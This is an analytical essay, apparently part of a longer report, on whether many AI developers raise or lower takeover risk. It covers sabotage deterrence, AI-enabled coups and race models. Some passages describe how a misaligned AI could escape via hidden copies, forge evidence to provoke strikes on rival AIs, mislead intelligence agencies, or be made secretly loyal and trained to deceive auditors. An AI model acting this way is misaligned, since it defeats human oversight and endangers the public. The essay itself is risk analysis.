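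Hendrycks and colleagues might answer that covert sabotage is much less provocative than a missile strike and that states already spy on and hack one another. But a cyberattack may gain the attacker only a few weeks, because the defenders can restore a damaged model from a backup. Lasting damage probably requires destroying computers.

The forum post's author gives odds that suggest how much deterrence might help. He puts the chance that the leading project tries for dominance at two-thirds. If it does, he gives a one-in-four chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, which he defines as humanity's destruction or disempowerment. If the leader accepts a balance among states, he puts that chance at three in four. These odds imply an overall chance of catastrophe of about 58 percent. If deterrence halved the share of leaders who tried for dominance, to one-third, the chance would fall to about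 42 percent. These are one person's guesses, and leaders who accepted a balance only under threat might be more reckless than those who chose it freely.

### Would it restrain an AI?

The threat of sabotage restrains a state because its leaders have a country to lose. It could also restrain a misaligned AI that runs in a few known data centers and needs them. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had about 15 percent. An AI that used a large share of the world's computing power would therefore depend on sites that major armies know about.

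Deterrence would be much weaker after an AI escaped. An AI with hidden copies in 40 countries could lose its largest data center and keep running, and some of the copies might be in the countries that planned to attack it. The threat of attack also wouldn't deter an AI that expected people to delete it anyway. A state can promise to leave a rival's project alone if the rival stops short of dominance, but states would find it harder to offer a misaligned AI similar terms and keep them.

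Sabotage can work even if the threat of it doesn't deter an AI, because cutting off electricity still stops the machines the AI runs on. The attacking state only has to find those machines and reach them in time. MAIM is therefore more useful against a misaligned AI early on, while its developer still believes the AI is under control, than after the AI has spread.

An AI could also turn sabotage to its advantage. It could forge evidence that a competing company was about to achieve superintelligence, and so prompt a foreign army to destroy the one AI strong enough to oppose it. If intelligence agencies relied on AI to interpret satellite images and intercepted messages, the AI might be able to mislead them without forging anything. States would need some human sources of evidence that didn't pass through an AI.

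### Coups by people who use AI

Human factions complicate the contest because an AI strong enough to take power for itself could also take it for someone else. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and rosehadshar (2025) compare AI takeover with a coup in which a small group uses superhuman AI it controls to seize power. They consider the two dangers similarly important, but coups much more neglected.

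Forethought identifies three ways AI could make coups easier. First, leaders could replace soldiers and officials, who might refuse an order, with AIs loyal only to them. Robot soldiers might obey the head of state as readily as the law, especially if an army bought them hurriedly in a crisis and nobody had decided what they should do when the two conflicted.

The second is secret loyalty. A chief executive could tell the company's AIs to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation could pass the loyalty on. Years later, an army might buy robots that had passed every security test but would act on his order. The third is exclusive access. A few people who had superhuman AI to themselves could use it to design weapons, plan strategy or hack the army's robots while everyone else had only weaker models.

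Forethought thinks the risk of a coup is much higher if there is only one leading AI project, but still serious if there are several. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the best way for someone to take over the world might be to first stage a coup in whichever country leads in superhuman AI.

A misaligned AI could benefit from all this. It could help an ambitious minister gain power and make itself indispensable, much as the Spanish conquistadors won allies among local rulers who wanted to defeat their neighbors. People preparing a coup would also weaken the protections against AI takeover. To make an AI secretly loyal to them, they would have to train it to deceive auditors, and they could hardly ask those auditors to check whether the AI really was loyal. Forethought warns that a coup with a deceptively misaligned AI could succeed for a while, until the AI seized power from the people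 who had used it.

The defenses overlap as well, since auditors who search a model for hidden loyalties might also find hidden goals of its own. Forethought recommends that developers share their AI's capabilities with several independent parties, that armies buy AI from several suppliers, and that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. If three companies each supplied AI to control a tenth of an army's strength, a plotter who corrupted one of them would control 10 percent of that strength. By the table above, that would be too little unless the human-run units had lost almost all their effectiveness. But this protection depends on the other suppliers' AIs staying loyal, and it fails if all three share a flaw.

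### Companies and the 23 percent estimate

AI companies have some of the powers of states. Segal notes that American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government spent roughly $3.3 billion on nondefense AI research and development in fiscal 2025. The companies also understand their models better than regulators do, and they could cut off a weaker country's access in a dispute. A company facing a rogue AI can also switch off its own machines, provided it notices the problem and the shutdown works.

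AI companies are still subject to governments. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a post first published in Forethought's newsletter, nonplus (2026) estimates a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that people solve alignment, so AIs reliably do what their controllers intend. It combines the author's gut feelings with a simple model whose inputs are also gut feelings, and the ranges are wide.

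Most of the risk involves a head of government. In the two most likely routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, or a democratic leader allies with a leading AI company. Routes led only by the head of a company add up to about 8 percent, roughly a third of the total. They are less likely mainly because the company's government can see it becoming too powerful and stop it.

The 23 percent applies only if both assumptions hold. Someone who put the chance of superintelligence this century at 80 percent, and the chance that alignment is then solved at 50 percent, would put the chance that both hold and this outcome follows at about 9 percent. Because the estimate assumes solved alignment, it has little direct bearing on a misaligned AI, but the reason for the low company figure is relevant, since an AI that had secretly gained control of its developer would face the same government.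 The AI might attract less suspicion than a chief executive building a private army, because the company could look normal from outside. It could also avoid the confrontation by offering the head of government an alliance, which is one of the two most likely routes in the estimate.

### A government strong enough to stop an AI

To stop a company from seizing power, a government needs the ability to inspect data centers, the authority to close them, and probably powerful AI of its own. It could also use all of these against its opponents. In the estimate, the state is both the main reason companies are unlikely to take over and the most likely place for someone else to seize power.

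The dispute between Anthropic and the American military shows how corporate and government power can conflict. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused and designated the company a supply-chain risk, while American forces were still using Claude in operations against Iran. Segal writes that the designation appears to be an attempt to punish Anthropic and intimidate other technology companies. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November 2026 that a federal appeals court had upheld the designation and accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Another federal court had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation.

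The court's reasoning makes some sense, because an army can't safely depend on AI that a private company could turn against it. But if the army can remove every restriction the company sets, the company can no longer refuse to help with a coup. Londono (2026) warns in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits. Yet the companies want more government control in some respects. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called on the same day for strict limits on AI.

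Courts, legislatures and elections are meant to check a strong government, but they may be too slow. A president with a vast AI workforce could have many questionable orders carried out before a court ruled on the first. Rose Hadshar, a Forethought researcher quoted by Qureshi, doubts that checks which evolved over centuries at human speed will carry over to AI.

Stronger government powers can lower one risk and raise another. Suppose a new agency cut the chance of an AI takeover from 10 percent to 4 percent but raised the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 3 percent to 8 percent. The combined risk would fall only from 13 percent to 12 percent. If limits on the agency's powers kept the risk of dictatorship at 4 percent, the combined risk would fall to 8 percent.

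One such limit is to separate the power to stop an AI from the power to use it. An agency that can close a data center but can't give orders to the models inside is less dangerous than one that can do both. Several bodies could each hold the power to stop an AI. If a regulator, a court and a legislative committee each had an independent 60 percent chance of recognizing a dangerous AI and ordering a halt, the chance that at least one would do so is about 94 percent. This arrangement would also produce more false alarms. If each had a 10 percent chance of wrongly stopping a safe AI, at least one would do so about 27 percent of the time.

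These bodies would also need authority over the government's own AI. If they could close every data center except the army's, they would stop a rogue company but leave the head of government without a rival. Armies will resist outside control, particularly if they fear that a foreign enemy has not accepted the same, so that control may depend on the kind of mutual inspection that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend for MAIM.

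## Whether more AI developers raise or lower the total risk

Governments, armies and rival AIs can all make a takeover attempt less likely to succeed. But each additional developer is another possible source of an attempt, and competition may lead every developer to take less care. More developers make people safer only if they reduce an attempt's chance of success enough to outweigh these two effects.

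Let *n* be the number of developers, *a* the probability that a given developer's AI attempts a takeover, and *s* the probability that an attempt succeeds. If the developers are independent, the probability that at least one takeover succeeds is

1 − (1 − *as*)^*n*.

For illustration, if there is one developer, *a* is 20 percent, and *s* is 80 percent, the risk is 16 percent. If there are five developers with the same *a*, the chance of at least one attempt is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. The total risk is then below 16 percent only if *s* is below about 17 percent. Rivals would have to cut an attempt's chance of success by almost four-fifths to make up for the extra attempts.

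If a race raised *a* to 30 percent, *s* would have to be below 11 percent for five developers to be safer than one. But strong rivals might also deter AIs from attempting a takeover. If that cut *a* to 5 percent, five developers would be safer even if two in three attempts succeeded. The table shows the value *s* must stay below to keep the total risk under 16 percent.

| Developers | 5% chance of an attempt each | 20% chance each | 30% chance each |
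|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Any value | 42% | 28% |
| 5 | 69% | 17% | 11% |
| 30 | 12% | 3% | 2% |

The calculations so far assume that each AI acts alone. If an AI acting alone has a 10 percent chance of success and *a* is 20 percent, five developers produce a total risk of just under 10 percent. If there is also a 10 percent chance that the AIs attempt a takeover together, and a joint attempt has an 80 percent chance of success, the total rises to 17 percent and the advantage over a single developer is gone. If a race also raises *a* to 30 percent, the total is 21 percent. Joint attempts are more likely if the AIs share a flaw. In the extreme case, either all five AIs attempt a takeover together or none attempts one, and the risk is the same as with one developer.

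The formula also assumes that people learn nothing from a failed attempt. If the first failure led every developer to shut down its dangerous systems, five developers would be safer than one as long as *s* was below 24 percent, rather than 17 percent. Carlsmith doubts that people would learn so well. Penalizing an AI for lying might teach it to avoid only the lies that people can detect. More capable AIs would give fewer warnings whether or not they were aligned, and some developers would continue anyway. He compares this to climate change, which is still getting worse more than a century after the first calculations of the greenhouse effect, partly because so many actors contribute to it.

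### Why competition might cause more attempts

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can move faster by neglecting safety. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. Teams also want different things, which the model represents as enmity, *e*. This ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

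If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of

μ/(*en*),

or 1 if that is smaller. A team that cuts safety slightly improves its chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the added danger costs it something only if it wins, which happens one time in *n*. More teams therefore give each team less reason to be careful. With μ and *e* both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five.

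If every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With *e* at 1 and a lead of 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of 10 percent. Adding teams shrinks the average lead and makes a disaster more likely. This complicates the hope that close competitors will restrain one another's AIs, because a small lead makes a takeover harder but also gives the leader a reason to take fewer safety precautions.

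The result can reverse if each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and the best of many teams is seldom weak. More teams can therefore make a race safer, but only when capability matters much more than cutting corners. With *e* at 0.5 and μ at 6, the chance of disaster is about 2 percent for two teams and 0.5 percent for five.

In more recent models, companies choose how fast to develop AI. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), each company decides how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Reaching more capable AI earlier improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company ruins them all. Each company weighs only its own share of the danger it adds, while getting the full benefit of moving ahead of its rivals. With more companies, each one's share of the danger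 is smaller and there are more rivals to take the prize from.

In Gan's main example, the chance of catastrophe during takeoff is 53 percent with two companies, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. The increase comes entirely from faster development, because Gan assumes that the number of companies doesn't change the total danger at any given speed. Gan took the 75 percent figure from the AI Futures Project as an input, and the model's results depend on it. With that input, a shared limit on research would reduce the three-company risk by 69 percentage points, compared with 21 points if the input were 25 percent.

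Neither model allows one developer's AI to help contain another's. They are therefore evidence about *a*, the chance that something goes wrong at each developer, but not much evidence about *s*. In Gan's example, four companies would be safer than two if the additional rivals prevented a little over a third of the catastrophes. That might be achievable if the gaps between the companies were small.

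Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts some of it from safety to speed. Beyond a critical market size, the firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, even though they should expect building it to leave them worse off. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that a worse shared catastrophe makes racing rational in more situations. Holding back does little to protect a company that would suffer the same catastrophe if its rival went ahead.

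Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond to rivals in this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people race each other over at least five rounds. In each round, a participant could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely, and every unsafe move raised that participant's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The study's preregistered predictions failed. Participants were no more careful when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

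An exploratory analysis then found that participants were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so. They also seemed to take more risks when they were behind, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. The experiment supports the idea that recklessness spreads between rivals. But setbacks hurt only the risk-taker and every race had two players, so it can't show how people treat a shared danger or what a third competitor would change.

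Developers may also misjudge the danger even without pressure from rivals. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone. If each developer has an independent 5 percent chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one, the chance that at least one does so is 23 percent with five developers and 64 percent with 20. In an older model, from *To regulate or not* (2019), a larger group is also more likely to include a team that ignores safety and wins.

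Rendall and colleagues argue that a race between the United States and China would make all this worse by leaving less time for alignment research, encouraging secrecy and making it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety. In the AI Futures Project's scenario about competing AIs, for example, OpenBrain makes its AI more efficient by letting it reason in a form that people can't read, and NeuroMorph soon does the same. Elaris keeps its AI's reasoning readable to catch cheating, and falls further behind despite having more computing power.

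The best argument for racing is that a leader has time to be careful. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States take extra time on safety when it mattered most. This fits Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a bigger lead makes the winner safer. But Katzke and Futerman point out in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that AI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if its capabilities grew extremely fast, which would also make it hardest to control. A leader would also have to choose to use its lead for safety, and a government that raced because it feared its rival might be reluctant to do so.

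### What published estimates say about success

Carlsmith's 2021 report puts a number on each step toward an existential catastrophe by 2070. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AIs that plan, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (65 percent).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80 percent).
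3. Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use (40 percent).
4. Some of these AIs seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage (65 percent).
5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power (40 percent).
6. The result is an existential catastrophe (95 percent).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5 percent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent, in a note that did not revise the individual steps. The original numbers are now mainly of historical interest, because the first two steps look far more likely than they did in 2021. Treating both as certain raises the original total to about 10 percent. Carlsmith had also warned that the result was unstable, ranging from about 1 percent to about 40 percent when he tried low and high values for each step.

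The fourth step roughly corresponds to the chance of at least one serious attempt and the fifth to the chance of success. But the 40 percent covers both worlds with one dominant AI and worlds with many. Preventing a single winner would be extremely valuable if the 40 percent is the average of 70 percent in the first kind of world and 10 percent in the second, but it would hardly matter if the figure is 40 percent in both. Carlsmith thought that the main routes to power, such as hacking and persuasion, would matter in roughly similar ways in both kinds of world.

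Other well-known estimates don't separate the two worlds either. Gan cites a 2022 estimate from the group Samotsvety Forecasting of a 25 percent chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100, and surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk of catastrophe at 5 to 10 percent. These figures combine the chance of an attempt with the chance of success. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, suggests that worlds with many AIs tend to be safer, but it doesn't estimate success rates.

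The forum post about the geopolitical singularity comes closer, because it gives separate odds for a leading project that tries for dominance and one that accepts a balance of power. But these are again total risks, and they include disasters that human leaders cause. The AI Futures Project's scenario is fiction, but in it Agent-4 and Deep-2 estimate their chance of success at 10 percent in a world of several strong AIs. None of these sources gives one estimate of a takeover attempt's chance of success for a world with one winner and another for a world with many strong actors. The values of *s* in the examples above are therefore guesses, and anyone who claims to know how many developers would be safest is relying on similar guesses.

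### One project or several

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams was to encourage them to merge. A single project would have no competitors and could devote more time to safety. But if its AI attempted a takeover, nothing of similar strength would oppose it. With *s* at 80 percent, a single project would need an *a* below about 12 percent to be safer than five developers that each have an *a* of 20 percent and an *s* of 10 percent.

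Merging one country's AI companies would not produce a single project worldwide. In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson write that it is unclear whether combining the efforts of the United States and its allies would increase or reduce racing with China. Better security would probably make it harder for China to steal the AI, but the project's importance might make China try harder. If the merger was meant to beat China, American leaders might find it politically difficult to pause at the crucial time, even with a larger lead.

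Two rival national projects could be riskier than either one developer or five. If each still has a 20 percent chance of producing an attempt, and a single strong opponent cuts *s* only to 50 percent, the total risk is 19 percent, compared with 16 percent for one developer. The risk from two projects would be lower if they could monitor each other, or if each put enough effort into safety to lower *a*.

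A merger also makes it more important to choose the right AI. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the American government forces OpenBrain to sell most of its computing power to Elaris, whose AI looks more trustworthy in tests. The government chooses well, and the combined company spends 20 percent of its computing power on alignment and control. If the tests had been wrong, the government would have handed most of the country's AI hardware to the misaligned AI.

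### Close competitors and the pace of development

Keeping several companies close together avoids that single point of failure but keeps the pressure to hurry. In Gan's model, a company that slows down alone does little to reduce the risk. If one of three companies almost stops its research, the other two slow down only partly, and the risk falls from 75 percent to 57 percent. Applying the same limit to all three would reduce it to 6 percent.

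In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and three other companies agreed to voluntary safety controls and outside audits under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan notes that the accord sets no limit on how fast they develop AI. In the model, raising every company's safety spending from 5 percent of its computing power to 25 percent makes all of them race faster, because research has become less dangerous. The risk still falls, but only to 54 percent. If the companies also had a common limit on research, the risk would be about 4 percent.

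Several developers have also called for binding limits on the pace of AI. The effect on the gaps between companies would depend on how the limits worked. If the leader were three months ahead and every company had to stop at the same level of capability until regulators were satisfied, the follower would catch up during the pause. If each company had to wait three months after reaching that level, the leader would start again just as the follower arrived, and the gap would remain. A rule that bound only American companies would help Chinese companies catch up or overtake them.

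Closing the gap would make a takeover by the leader's AI less likely to succeed. But if the limit later expired and the companies resumed level with each other, each might have more reason to cut corners. A pause would therefore work best if companies used it to make their systems safer and some other constraint remained when it ended. Gan adds that under equal limits a company has the same incentive to cheat for an advantage, so someone would have to verify compliance.

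### Wide access

Wide access can mean letting many people run powerful AIs or publishing the research behind them. The first greatly increases the number of places where a takeover attempt could begin. If a thousand organizations each had a 0.1 percent chance of running an AI that attempted a takeover, *s* would have to stay below about 17 percent for the total risk to be under 16 percent. That is the same threshold as for five developers with an *a* of 20 percent, because both cases average one attempt. Wide access also gives more people a capable AI to defend themselves with, which lowers *s*. But a thousand copies of one model do not act independently, so they could all fail together.

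Publishing research could reduce the pressure to race. In Gan's model, if every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead of the others. Any company that sped up would speed up its rivals too, bringing the danger closer without improving its own chance of winning. The companies would therefore voluntarily slow to the pace a common rule would set.

This result depends on complete and immediate publication. A company that waited a few months to publish would still have a head start, and foreign rivals could use the discoveries without publishing their own. The predicted pace is also implausibly slow, with companies spending only 0.06 percent of their computing power on capability research, partly because the model leaves out any incentive to improve products for current customers. The result is more useful for explaining how publication would affect incentives than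 for forecasting.

### Plan A

The most ambitious proposal, the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* (July 2026), combines several of these policies. In this scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, which allows dozens of companies around the world to catch up with the leaders. Countries also deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each could destroy the others' AI hardware. The scenario is a recommendation that the AI Futures Project doesn't expect governments to follow, though it does try to predict what would happen if they did.

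Plan A is meant to lower both *a* and *s*. The delay gives researchers more time to align AIs, and publication lets outsiders notice when a company is being careless. A misaligned AI would also face many strong opponents, because dozens of companies would be at a similar level. But with 30 developers and an *a* of 20 percent, *s* would have to be below 3 percent to keep the total risk under 16 percent. If better alignment cut *a* to 5 percent, *s* could be as high as 12 percent. Having many developers is therefore not enough by itself, and the delay also has to make AIs much safer.

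Treating the companies as 30 independent developers is also misleading, because public research would make their methods more alike, so a hidden flaw could affect them all. But publication would let many more people search for such a flaw.

Delay doesn't always reduce risk. In Gan's model, an extra month gives safety research time to advance, but it also leaves existing dangerous systems running for another month. In the three-company race, the benefit from research is about four times as large as the added risk from those systems. If safety research made no progress, delay would only add risk. So an 11-year delay is valuable mainly if people spend those years learning to make AI safe.

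Armstrong and colleagues found that teams usually take more risks when they know one another's capabilities. This seems to count against Plan A's openness, but publishing the research also gives rivals the means to catch up, so a small lead is worth less. Armstrong and colleagues themselves suggested that teams share technology to reduce enmity.

The deal would also have to withstand cheating. A secret project could learn from everyone else's research and publish nothing, so every discovery of its own would put it further ahead. It would need a lot of hardware, which inspectors might find, but better methods could gradually reduce the amount it needed. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concludes that verification slows a race while AI is still developing but creates instability near the end, when a project might break the deal and finish before anyone could respond. That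 would be harder with dozens of companies close to the frontier, because the cheater would have to stay ahead of all of them.

Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about cooperation between states. They think the United States and China face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer that both hold back and would race only if it expected the other to. For example, suppose a state values mutual restraint at 10, racing alone at 6, both racing at 2, and holding back while the other races at 0. It should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other side will too. In a prisoner's dilemma, it should race whatever the other side does.

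*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that fear of a rival's dominance, usually the main reason for racing, is an equally good reason to want an agreement that prevents anyone from becoming dominant. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is currently racing to superintelligence, and warn that American talk of a race could persuade it to start. If they are right, a deal like Plan A would begin with more trust than its critics assume. But if states privately preferred racing alone to mutual restraint, they would be in a prisoner's dilemma. Trust would not be enough, and inspections would have to make cheating worse for a state than complying.
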